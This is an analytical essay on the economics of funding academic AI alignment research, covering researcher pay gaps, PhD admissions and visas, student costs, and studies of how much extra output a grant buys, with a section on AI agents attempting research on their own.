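One year of the top pay gap therefore costs about as much as 36 years of a PhD student's time. For most researchers the gap is far smaller:

| Researchers compared | Yearly gap, 2015 dollars | Yearly gap, today's prices | How long $10 million would cover one person |
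|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% in each sector, 2021 | $1,548,000 | $2,167,000 | 4.6 years |
| Top 10% in each sector, 2021 | $331,600 | $464,000 | 22 years |
| Average man, 2011–2021 | $65,000 | $91,000 | 110 years |
| Average woman, 2011–2021 | $36,000 | $50,000 | 198 years |

The table uses earnings from Akcigit and colleagues and leaves out overhead. The averages are only a rough guide to what one person would gain by moving, because the academic group includes PhD students and part-time teachers, whose pay is low. But researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than similar people who moved between universities. On the average salary of $93,000 for men in academia, that would be about $59,000 more, close to the $65,000 in the table.

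The price comparison doesn't show which option would produce more research. At 100 hours of supervision per student-year, as in the earlier example, 164 student-years would need 16,400 hours. A professor with 350 hours a year for supervision would take about 47 years to provide them. The students could produce a great deal if they were spread across many labs with time to supervise them, but they might produce very little in a lab whose only professor had just left for a company.

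The professor's value is just as uncertain. A professor with 350 hours a year for supervision could supervise about 16 projects over 4.6 years, but only if someone else paid for the students and GPUs. Some of these projects would have happened without the payment, because the university could hire a replacement and students could find other supervisors. A professor with rare expertise, or the only one at a university who works on alignment, would be harder to replace.

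A funder might not need to match the company's full salary. Many academics already accept lower pay, presumably because they value choosing their own questions, teaching or job security. Even a matching salary might not keep someone who is leaving to get more compute. Academics in CSET's survey cited pay more often than computing, but the survey covered researchers in general, not specifically people with a job offer.

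Funders would also find it hard to know whose salaries to raise. Only about one in a hundred academic AI researchers aged 40 or over moved to industry in 2021, so a funder who raised the salaries of a hundred of them would mostly be paying people who would have stayed anyway. Waiting until a professor has an outside offer would avoid much of that waste, but it would also give other professors a reason to seek offers.

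## Are labs short of students, of money to pay them, or of time to supervise them?

Many more people apply for computing PhDs in the US than universities admit, so a lab that wants another student is more likely to lack money or supervision time than a candidate. Doubts about future funding probably caused most of the cuts to PhD places in 2026. Visa problems also contributed, but by an unknown amount. AI agents can now do much of the programming that students do, but somebody still has to direct and check the agents' work.

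### Four explanations for a missing student

A professor who can't get enough students may be facing any of four problems, and each would leave different evidence.

| Problem | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few able applicants | Funded places stay empty, or departments fill them with weaker students |
| Too few funded places | Departments reject people they would once have admitted, and admit more as soon as money arrives |
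| Visas | International students stop applying, or accept offers and never arrive, while domestic numbers hold up |
| Too little supervision | Professors turn students away even when somebody else would pay for them |

Students with their own fellowships would provide a good test of whether labs are short of time to supervise. The NSF's graduate fellowship pays a student $37,000 a year and gives the university another $16,000, for three years, according to the website College Help Guide. A professor who turns down a student with such a fellowship probably isn't short of money. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often this happens.

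### Nine applications for every offer

The average computing department in the US and Canada received 378 PhD applications in 2025, made 42 offers and enrolled 22 new students, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. These figures cover all of computing and do not count machine learning applicants separately.

Nine applications per offer overstates the surplus of students, because the same people apply to many departments. The 47,267 applications came from about 4,700 people if everyone applied to ten departments, or about 9,500 if everyone applied to five, and 3,140 students enrolled. Some of those without a place would also have been unsuited to research.

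At the 63 departments with complete records, applications rose 78% in three years, yet the number of new computer science PhD students in 2025 was 16% below its 2021 peak. Part of the rise could come from each person applying to more places.

Reports of a collapse in graduate computing enrolment are mostly about master's students. Total master's enrolment in computer science fell by about 26% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. Total PhD enrolment rose by 5% to a record, because the many students admitted in the early 2020s hadn't yet graduated. Most labs therefore won't feel the full effect of the smaller recent PhD intake for several years.

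The only figures for 2026 combine all fields. *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* (Miller and Smith) reports that 55 major research universities made 15% fewer PhD offers than the year before. Domestic applications rose by 3% and international applications fell by 21%. If computing followed the same pattern, its applications and offers would have fallen by almost the same percentage, leaving competition for each place roughly unchanged.

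Domestic students provide the clearest evidence, because they don't need visas. Public universities in the same group cut domestic offers by an average of 13% even though domestic applications rose by 2%, according to the University of Arizona. A lack of applicants can't easily explain that cut. Miller and Smith add that universities turned away highly qualified applicants in AI, but they don't say how many, and they work for an association that lobbies for federal research money.

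Alignment labs may also gain applicants from other subjects. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in September 2026. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. One respondent wrote that the main change they were considering was a move into AI safety. One comment is weak evidence of a trend, and a mathematician might need a year or more to learn the field.

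### How much do visas matter?

At least 64% of the new computer science PhD students in 2025 came from abroad, so visa rules could greatly reduce the supply of students. In late May 2025, the State Department stopped scheduling new student visa interviews for about three weeks, when many admitted students needed one.

Most international students who wanted to come evidently managed to. In computing, at least 47% of international offers led to an enrolment in 2025, compared with at least 53% of domestic offers. (Both figures could be higher, because departments didn't know the residency of 247 new students.) If large numbers of international students had failed to get visas, the gap would have been large.

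But a smaller visa effect could explain much of that year's fall. If 55% of international offers had led to an enrolment the year before, a drop to 47% would mean about 340 fewer students. The total fall among departments that reported both years was 437 students, from 3,419 to 2,982, according to the Computing Research Association. Without the 2024 figure for offers, there's no way to tell whether the rate dropped that much.

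Physics departments have said more about their reasons. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) estimated that first-year graduate enrolment fell by 7% to 9% in 2025. In AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025), over half of the programmes that had planned a smaller intake gave lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason. Visa disruption also significantly affected international students. AIP found that more than 60% of physics and astronomy PhD programmes received fewer international applications for 2026. Fewer applications may matter more than refused visas in the long run, since people who expect trouble can apply to other countries.

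Hiring postdocs from abroad became harder too. In September 2025 a presidential proclamation put a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new H-1B work visa petitions for people outside the US. The fee is more than many postdocs cost in a year, but it didn't apply to the exchange visas that many foreign postdocs use instead.

### Fewer places despite more spending

Median research spending at US computing departments rose by 16% in 2024–25, the largest increase in five years, according to the Computing Research Association. This increase seems to contradict the idea that departments cut student places for lack of money.

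But the increase was uneven across departments. Allen and Taufer report that spending at the 90th percentile of departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while it stayed nearly flat at the 10th and 25th percentiles. A new grant to a richer department helps a student who can't find a place at a poorer one only if the richer department admits more people.

Spending also mostly reflects grants that professors won in earlier years, but a new student needs funding for the next five or six. Federal agencies have been cancelling grants partway through, and Miller and Smith say some universities now require departments to show where the money will come from before admitting students. Students who have lost their grants often move onto emergency university funding, which can't then be used to pay for new students.

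*A message from President Kornbluth about funding and the talent pipeline*, published in May 2026, reported that federally funded research on campus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, had fallen by more than 20% in a year. Growth in funding from other sources made up only part of the loss. Outside the business school and one master's programme, departments expected nearly 20% fewer new graduate students than in 2024. Several senior professors with long records of winning grants told Sally Kornbluth, MIT's president, that they were cutting students and postdocs. These professors had presumably had time to supervise them, so money was the limit.

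If departments are cautious because of uncertainty, a modest grant that reliably lasts five years could lead to more admissions than a larger one-year grant. This is an inference, as none of these sources compares grants of different lengths.

Universities fund more PhD students than outside grants do. According to the Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support*, grants and other outside money pay for a third of supported computing PhD students. Another 41% are teaching assistants, whom universities pay almost entirely from their own funds. New undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 13% in 2025, and if the decline continues, departments may need fewer teaching assistants and have fewer PhD places to offer, even if research grants recover.

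Moving one of these assistants from teaching to research frees about 20 hours a week at UNC-Chapel Hill, but the department then has to find another teacher.

### What a student costs

In 2025–26, the median nine-month stipend for a research assistant in computer science was $26,000 at public universities and about $39,000 at private ones. The full cost of a student is much higher. *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026), from the engineering school of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, lists a PhD student at $50,588 a year, including tuition and health insurance, and a postdoc at $71,233.

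Overhead widens the gap, because universities don't charge it on tuition. At an assumed rate of 50%, the student costs a grant about $66,000 and the postdoc about $107,000. A postdoc is still the better choice for some labs with little time for supervision, since postdocs need less of it and can supervise students themselves.

Overhead rates are higher at some universities. MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* sets the rate at 62% for most federal grants on campus, so a $50,000 stipend there would cost $81,000 before benefits and tuition.

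According to Stanford University's *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026), the university will pay 75% of a research assistant's tuition from 2026–27, up from 55%, but only on grants that carry its full overhead rate. It pays 40% on other grants. The increase saves a lab about $8,500 a year for a typical assistant, which implies a full tuition bill of about $42,500. The lab's share is then about $10,600 on a full-overhead grant and $25,500 on any other. A funder who negotiates lower overhead will therefore lose some of the saving to an extra $15,000 a year in tuition for each student.

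Stanford found that the cost of a research assistant rose by about 45% between 2016 and 2026. Prices in general rose by almost 40%, so most of this was inflation. The increase strains lab budgets because grants to individual researchers haven't kept up.

### Does more money bring more researchers?

A funder who spends more on salaries can get more researchers or just pay the existing ones more. Which happens depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, the percentage by which the number of willing researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If all the money goes on pay:

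$$\text{growth in researchers} \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times \text{growth in spending}$$

With an ε of 0.5, spending 10% more produces about 3% more researchers and 7% higher pay. With an ε of 4, it produces about 8% more researchers and 2% higher pay.

The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that the supply of scientists and engineers was quite inelastic. Using US survey data on pay, he found that federal research spending significantly raised their wages, especially in fields close to defence. Estimates of how much research the spending bought could be 30% to 50% too high if they ignored this. Goolsbee also warned that companies with no federal funding would do less research because higher wages would make it more expensive.

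When Paul Romer wrote *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* in 2000, the US government mostly subsidised demand for scientists and engineers by paying for research, and assumed that universities would respond by training enough people. Romer thought they often wouldn't, and proposed supporting supply directly, including through fellowships that students could take to the university of their choice.

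Students seem to respond to such offers. In *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, Richard Freeman, Tanwin Chang and Hanley Chiang studied more than 50 years of applications for the NSF's graduate fellowships and found that more people applied when the stipend was worth more relative to other options. But applying for a fellowship is much easier than starting a science career, and some of the extra applicants would have done a PhD anyway.

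Goolsbee's result probably applies poorly to today's PhD students. Universities set stipends and have many applicants per place, so they can admit more students without raising stipends. Extra money for students should therefore mostly fund more students. The result probably applies better to experienced alignment researchers, because there are few of them and training another takes years. A funder who added tens of millions of dollars for senior posts might mostly raise salaries or move people between employers. A single $200,000 grant is too small to affect pay across the field.

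### How many students can a professor supervise?

No study appears to have measured how many hours machine learning professors spend supervising each student, but departments' student numbers give a rough idea of the load. The median department awards 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor. At the 63 departments with complete records, about 7.4 PhD students are enrolled for every doctorate awarded in 2025. Multiplying the two figures gives about 3.3 students per professor. Well-known machine learning labs can be several times larger, with postdocs and senior students doing much of the day-to-day supervision.

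The supervision load is probably rising. The Computing Research Association found that the number of tenure-track professors had fallen at every rank, with the smallest fall among associate professors (1.1%) and the largest among assistant professors (6.6%). If those falls happened in the same year as the 5% rise in PhD enrolment, and in similar departments, the number of students per professor rose by between 6% and 12%. Departments expect to hire more assistant professors next year.

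Some evidence suggests that supervision time is not the usual limit. In the 2022 survey by Gelles and colleagues, about half of researchers said they would spend extra project money on hiring first, so they presumably thought they could find somebody and had time to manage them. But some wanted to hire engineers, who may need less guidance than a new student, and researchers answering a hypothetical question may forget how much time a new person takes.

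### Can AI agents do the students' work?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can carry out a long task by itself, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. If agents can do a student's work, a lab could grow without waiting for admissions or visas.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

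For each paper, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central research question. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate GPU credits. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

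The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original researchers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

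Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and might also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when they repeated one test with it, but newer models may do better.

The test also had no supervisor. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but nobody told the agents that their data was too weak. A professor might have told them in the first weekly meeting. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can do a student's programming, but weaker evidence about what a student and professor could achieve with agents.

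The personas test is also relevant to alignment. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect. Kirgis and colleagues thought this finding was potentially interesting, even though the paper as a whole failed.

### From writing code to checking it

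In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), particle physicists call technical implementation the largest bottleneck between an idea and a result. They expect agents to free students to learn physics instead of writing every line of code. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) makes the same point about the physical sciences generally, but warns that the time once spent writing code now goes into verifying it.

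*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a more extreme example, in which groups of agents worked for a few weeks and produced notes, drafts, proofs and code that the researchers estimated would take months to review. Machine-checked proofs can reduce the reviewing needed in mathematics, but a machine can't easily check whether an alignment experiment measures deception or something else.

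The same paper mentions a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 US and UK scientists. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Checking doesn't necessarily cancel out the benefit, since a scientist who saves ten hours and spends three of them checking still gains seven.

Whether agents help a lab complete more projects depends on whose time they save. The lab described earlier has four students and 350 hours of supervision a year. Each project takes 100 of those hours, so the lab completes 3.5 projects a year. Suppose agents halve the student time per project. The students could then staff eight projects, but the lab would still complete 3.5. If the professor also had to spend 20 more hours per project checking the agents' work, the lab would complete only 2.9. If the students did the checking and brought the professor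 clearer results, so that each project took 80 hours of supervision, the lab would complete 4.4.

Agents could also free some of the professor's time. Professors surveyed by Bertolotti and colleagues spent about 12 hours a week on administration and fundraising. Saving two of those hours a week would give the 3.5-project lab about 100 more hours of supervision, enough for another project if agents had already reduced the need for students. Some of the gain would disappear if everyone used agents to write more grant proposals for the same money.

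Training students may take more supervision than before. A student can now use AI to produce a working experiment without understanding it, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that supervisors have to distinguish good AI-assisted output from the student's own understanding. A lab that publishes faster but trains students less well could be a poor choice for a funder who wants more people able to judge alignment research.

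### Who pays for the agents?

Agents are cheap compared with students, but they aren't free. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) describes research finding that agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) on coding tasks as a chatbot uses when asked about code. Most of the cost comes from text the agent reads rather than writes.

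In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. A lab that spent that much on one project a month would pay $36,000 a year, the same as the minimum PhD stipend at Vermont. The time needed to review the results could be a bigger constraint than the money. Kirgis and colleagues say thorough grading takes an expert days. At two working days each, twelve reviews would take about 190 hours, more than half of the supervision time in the 3.5-project lab.

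Nobody appears to have published figures on what academic machine learning labs spend on agents. The nearest evidence is a survey in which Brandenberger and colleagues asked 181 early-career mathematicians with AI subscriptions how they paid for them. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 62% paid at least partly themselves, 23% used funding or access from their department or university, 20% had help from their adviser or research group, and 12% got free access from an AI company.

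The survey was informal, and machine learning students may have better access through their labs. But if many of them also pay for their own tools, a few thousand dollars for subscriptions and model use could be one of the cheapest ways to help a lab's current students do more research. Compute credits would help only if students could spend them on the models they use, not just on renting GPUs.

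## How much does one more grant change what a lab produces?

In US health research, winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over five years, probably because many applicants who missed out found other money. Grants seem to have made more difference in places with few other funders. Many US computing labs may now have fewer other funders than they did a few years ago.

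### Comparing near winners with near losers

Professors who win grants publish more than those who don't, but many of them would have done so anyway, because reviewers try to pick productive people. Economists therefore compare applicants just above and just below the funding line, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose an agency ranks 100 proposals and has money for 30. The proposals ranked 30th and 31st are probably about equally good, but only the first is funded. If, across many such competitions, applicants just above the line go on to publish more than those just below it, the grants are the likely reason.

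Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used it on applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. They studied 54,742 applications for the NIH's standard research grant and 13,462 for its postdoctoral fellowship, which pays a new PhD graduate for up to three years. Reviewers score each proposal, and the NIH's institutes mostly fund the best-scoring ones until the money runs out.

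The line isn't perfectly sharp. Institutes sometimes fund a proposal out of order, some people turn down their fellowship, and many rejected professors revise their proposal and try again. About 24% of the research proposals that missed the line eventually got the grant. Jacob and Lefgren allowed for this by dividing the jump in publications at the line by the jump in the chance of getting the money. For fellowships, a score on the right side of the line raised that chance by 34 percentage points. Their estimate of 0.86 extra publications per fellowship therefore comes from a gap of only about 0.29 publications between the two sides:

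$$\frac{0.29 \text{ publications}}{0.34} \approx 0.86 \text{ publications per fellowship}$$

They also compared all winners with all losers, adjusting for their scores, backgrounds and earlier publications.

| Over five years | Research grant | Postdoctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Publications by unsuccessful applicants | about 14 | 4.6 |
| Extra publications, estimated at the funding line | 0.85 | 0.86 |
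| Extra publications, estimated from all applicants | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Approximate increase | 7% | 20% |

Both awards led to about one more publication, but the applicants would have published very different numbers without the grant. If one publication is a 7% increase, the applicant would have published about 14 (1 ÷ 0.07), and if it is a 20% increase, about 5 (1 ÷ 0.20).

The fellowship also cost roughly a tenth as much as the average research grant, for a similar number of extra publications. In 2003 its stipend was $35,000 to $50,000 a year, so three years at the top rate came to $150,000, plus a payment to the host institution. The host lab's own grants often pay for the postdoc's experiments, so the real difference in cost is somewhat smaller.

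The fellowship also seems to have kept some people in research. It raised the chance of publishing anything in the next five years by 11%, and of publishing at least five papers by 23%.

The estimate for research grants is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one publication fewer to 2.8 more, and even at 2.8, each extra publication would cost about $610,000. The estimate at the funding line may also be too low, because applicants who narrowly won had published less before applying than comparable applicants who narrowly lost. Jacob and Lefgren think the estimate from all applicants is probably too high, so they treat the two as rough bounds. Their published version of 2011, which covers only research grants, gives the same 7%.

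### Where the losers found money

When a professor loses a $1.7 million NIH grant, another agency, a foundation or the university may pay for the research instead, or a coauthor may cover more of the costs. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that this displacement explains much of their result.

To test the idea, they randomly chose about 500 researchers, looked up two papers each had published three to five years after applying, and read the acknowledgements. The average paper listed 2.45 sources of funding. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were less likely to mention the NIH but just as likely to mention at least one funder, and the number of funders they listed was not significantly different.

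This evidence fits displacement without proving it. Acknowledgements show who paid but not how much, and a project abandoned for lack of money leaves no paper to check. Jacob and Lefgren could measure replacement in dollars only for NSF funding, and they found that winning an NIH grant reduced a researcher's NSF funding by about $22,000 over five years, barely 1% of the average grant. They accept that their result could also mean that extra money does little for researchers who already publish 14 papers in five years.

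If displacement is the reason, the grant may still have funded someone else's research. Suppose a government agency and a foundation can each fund one lab, and both rank Dara's proposal first and Eli's second. When the agency funds Dara, the foundation funds Eli. Without the agency's money, the foundation would fund Dara, and Eli would get nothing. Dara does the same research in both cases, so a study of Dara would find that the agency's grant had no effect, even though the grant made Eli's project possible.

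Jacob and Lefgren also warn that their study measures what a grant does for its recipient, and that the effect on science as a whole could be much larger. This is only limited reassurance for an alignment funder, because the money its grant frees may go to a lab that works on something else.

Studies of whole universities avoid part of this problem, because they count research by everyone there who benefits. Payne and Siow found that an extra $1 million of federal funding led to about 10 more articles, according to Ejermo and Sofer's *When Colleges Graduate* (2024). Another university-level study, *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues, 2015), found about 19 more articles per $1 million in academic chemistry.

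At Payne and Siow's rate, $1.7 million of truly additional money would produce about 17 articles. A gain of only one would mean that, without the grant, other funding would have replaced more than 90% of it. That figure is far too precise, since the studies cover different fields, years and kinds of researcher, but it shows how displacement could explain why a grant has a small effect on one winner even though total spending has a large effect.

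### What a count of papers leaves out

Publications are a crude measure of what a grant achieves. A paper that took three years and an expensive dataset counts the same as one that took three months. A grant may also pay for training students, for software that other labs use, or for a professor to try something that fails but teaches the field something. If winners share methods or materials with applicants who lost, comparing the two groups will understate the grant's effect.

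A professor with more money might also write better papers instead of more of them. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* found a trade-off between quantity and quality among successful researchers at one leading US institution. But Jacob and Lefgren found little sign of a large gain in quality. They estimated that research grants raised citations by 8%, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

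Counting papers can also exaggerate the effect. When Jacob and Lefgren divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, a research grant added only 0.28 of a paper.

### Grants in Europe

The European Research Council (ERC) gives competitive five-year grants to individual researchers. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) followed 2007–2013 applicants for up to nine years. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, it found that winning had no significant overall effect on the number of papers or citations. Winners acknowledged more EU grants in their papers than losers did, but not more grants in total, so the losers had apparently found support elsewhere.

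However, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one extra paper found in the US. When Ghirelli and colleagues compared publications from before the award, where there should be no difference, the margin of error was about 4.5 papers for early-career applicants and 30 for senior ones.

They also compared how winners' and losers' output changed over time, which let them study winners far above the line. The top-ranked winners published more than the best-ranked losers, but the lowest-ranked winners did not. The best researchers may make better use of the money, or reviewers may have spotted people who were about to do well anyway. Similar trends before the award can't rule out the second explanation. The clearest gains were in chemistry, medicine, earth and space science, and two groups of social sciences. Engineering, which included computer science, was not among them.

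In Norway, one agency is the main funder in every field, so if displacement explains the small US effect, grants should matter more there, and they seem to. *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) estimates that a grant added 5.1 articles in the second to fourth years after the application, on top of the roughly 9.1 that followed unsuccessful applications. The increase also appeared in mathematics and natural sciences, and in technology.

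The direction of this result is more believable than its size. An increase of more than half is surprisingly large, because the raw gap between successful and unsuccessful applications was only 3.0 articles, and that gap probably overstates the effect of funding, since better researchers win more often. Adda and colleagues also had to infer where each funding line was, because they lacked full records of which panel had judged which proposal.

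Studies from other places with few funders found similar results. According to Ghirelli and colleagues' review, grants led to about two extra publications in Chile and the former Soviet Union, and about one in Argentina. In the former Soviet Union, grants also made scientists more likely to stay in science.

### When three Swedish colleges got research money

Ejermo and Sofer studied people with much less research funding than a typical NIH applicant. In 1999 Sweden turned three colleges, in Karlstad, Örebro and Växjö, into universities. Colleges received basic government funding only for teaching, while universities also received it for research. The staff didn't have to win an outside competition to benefit, although they may have had to compete for the money within their university.

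The decision was partly political. Expert evaluators had recommended promoting only Karlstad. This helps the study, because the three colleges weren't simply the ones experts thought were ready. Ejermo and Sofer compared people who already worked at the three colleges with similar people at colleges that weren't promoted.

Among staff who published at all, output rose by 89%, or about 0.57 publications a year. That implies they started from about 0.64 a year, compared with nearly three a year for the unsuccessful NIH applicants. The funding apparently let people do research they had lacked the time or money for. But it didn't get non-publishing staff to publish, and there was no overall gain after adjusting for paper quality.

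The increase was mostly in technical sciences and among people in research posts, with no clear effect on people in teaching posts. A grant may therefore do little for a professor at a teaching college unless it also frees them from some of their classes. The new status may also have helped, for instance by attracting collaborators, but Ejermo and Sofer attribute the increase in publications to funding, based on their analysis of departments.

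### Do younger researchers gain more?

An extra grant might matter more to a new professor, who has fewer other grants to fall back on. Jacob and Lefgren found that research grants had a larger effect on applicants under 45. *The Impact of NSF Support for Basic Research in Economics* (Arora and Gambardella, 2005) similarly found that NSF money helped young economists but did almost nothing for those in mid-career. For a young economist who had won a grant, another $10,000 led to roughly the equivalent of one single-authored paper in a leading journal. Economics needs little equipment, so small sums can go further than they would in a lab with staff.

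The pattern didn't hold in Norway, where Adda and colleagues found a smaller effect for researchers with less than ten years' experience. Young professors there may also have lacked other funders, but their older colleagues did too, and perhaps had established teams that could use the money immediately.

In a US study described by Ghirelli and colleagues, Wang, Jones and Wang compared junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Those who missed were more likely to leave, but those who stayed later wrote papers that were cited more than the winners' papers. This is probably partly because weaker researchers dropped out, although the difference remained after Wang and colleagues tried to account for that. The departures still matter to a funder who wants more people in a field.

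### Do returns fall as a lab gets richer?

If a professor spends the first grant on the best project and the second on the next best, each extra dollar will achieve less. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* argues this for health research, using two NIH studies of how much output each additional dollar produces at different funding levels. *Big Science vs. Little Science* cites an earlier finding that productivity stopped rising once NIH grants exceeded about $700,000 a year. Its own data, on Canadian researchers with much smaller grants, show no such plateau, though impact was only weakly related to funding.

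These comparisons don't show what would happen if a particular lab got more money. Labs with large budgets may do research that costs more per paper, such as clinical trials. They may also have better professors, which would make extra money look more useful than it is.

A lab with only one grant is also more exposed when funding is delayed. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, studied labs whose NIH grant renewals were delayed. In the two years around the delay, these labs cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the worst point, mostly by paying less to staff. Labs with other grants cut less. For a lab with no other money, a small grant that keeps a trained postdoc for six months could be worth more than the same amount added to a large budget.

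The opposite argument is that some researchers are so much better than others that they should get more funding, even if they already have plenty. Bertolotti and colleagues used their survey of professors to estimate how much research each could produce with the same funding and time. Within the same broad field, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Comparing people within narrower fields and making more adjustments reduced the ratio to about 29.

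Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that moving existing money and time to the people who could use them best would raise scientific output by about 160%. Under the existing allocation, the same increase would take about 40% more funding. They treat their figures as plausible upper limits. The estimates come from what professors said they would give up for more resources, so someone who overrates their own research will look productive.

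Both arguments are reasons to fund a productive researcher with little money. Such researchers are hard to find, because a funder who looks for a long list of publications and previous grants will mostly find researchers who already have money.

### Paying people to change subject

An alignment grant may mainly pay for a change of research topic, as in the earlier example of Ben, who moved from computer vision to alignment.

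*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated the cost of such moves in health research. The NIH sometimes holds a competition for a few million dollars in grants on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers looked at how much each competition offered, who applied, and how closely its topic matched their earlier work. Scientists who applied to a competition on an unfamiliar topic gave up a more familiar project for a chance at the money, so their choices show how they weighed the two.

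Myers measured the match with software that compares the subjects of two documents and gives more weight to rare subjects. By this measure, getting a scientist to move one standard deviation away from their earlier work took about four times as much expected funding (the size of the grant times the chance of winning it). An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the extra cost at $1 million a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimates that a 30% change of direction would take about $4 million.

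One standard deviation isn't a dramatic change. Myers illustrates this with a team that had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and three projects it could do next, spaced about one standard deviation apart. They range from testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys to finding a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses.

The $4 million is the research funding a scientist would need to expect before preferring the new direction, not the cost of retraining. Scientists would need that much partly for practical reasons, since a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000 and years of specialised training may be less useful on another topic. They may also like what they already do.

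Few funders have to pay that much, because they don't need the average scientist to change topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) explains that scientists were far more likely to apply when the topic was close to their own, and the amount of money mattered much less. This is a problem for funders because the scientists who are easiest to attract will change their research least.

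Myers found that scientists who won a targeted grant published more than similar applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the grant's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also suggests that targeted calls may be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

Evidence from Europe is less encouraging. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied targeted calls by a Swedish foundation. Applicants shifted their research towards the topic more than similar scientists who didn't apply, but rejected applicants shifted about as much as winners. Writing the proposal may have changed people's plans, or the call may have attracted people who were already heading that way. In the second case, the funder's money did very little to change what people worked on.

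The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a study of grants in Norway and Switzerland, reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger changes of topic than open ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' work as a whole changed gradually. A funder that counts only the papers that mention its grant could therefore overestimate how much the grant changed a lab.

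Changing subject probably costs less in machine learning than in biomedicine, because the same GPUs can train a vision model or test a language model for deception, and many of the programming skills carry over. Attracting new students probably costs less than attracting professors, because students haven't yet built a career on another topic. Both points are inferences, as none of these studies measures the cost of moving into alignment.

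### Is money scarcer in computing now?

A grant is less likely to replace other funding when labs have less of it. The NSF's funding rate fell from 26% to 19%, which probably made each additional grant more valuable.

Suppose a professor who doesn't get an alignment grant would send the same idea to two other programmes, each with the NSF's average funding rate. At a 26% rate, the chance that both reject it is 55% (0.74 × 0.74). At 19%, it is 66% (0.81 × 0.81). A drop from 26% to 19% would therefore raise the share of alignment grants that pay for otherwise unfunded work by about a fifth, but about a third of the projects would still be funded elsewhere. These estimates are rough because well-known professors have a better chance than average, reviewers of the same proposal often agree, and the rates cover the whole NSF, not just computing.

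The lower rate also means that better proposals are now rejected, so a new funder can choose from stronger projects.

Total NSF funding stayed steady while the number of new grants fell, which Allen and Taufer take to mean that money is going to fewer, larger efforts. Another possible reason is that the agency paid for more years of each grant in advance, in which case part of the drop would be temporary.

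Money also seems scarcer in some departments than in others. Median research spending at US computing departments that award PhDs rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, but the latest year's growth was concentrated in the richest departments. Allen and Taufer also compared top-tier research universities by state. In states that qualify for an NSF programme to build research capacity, the median university spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal year 2024, compared with $14.9 million in other states.

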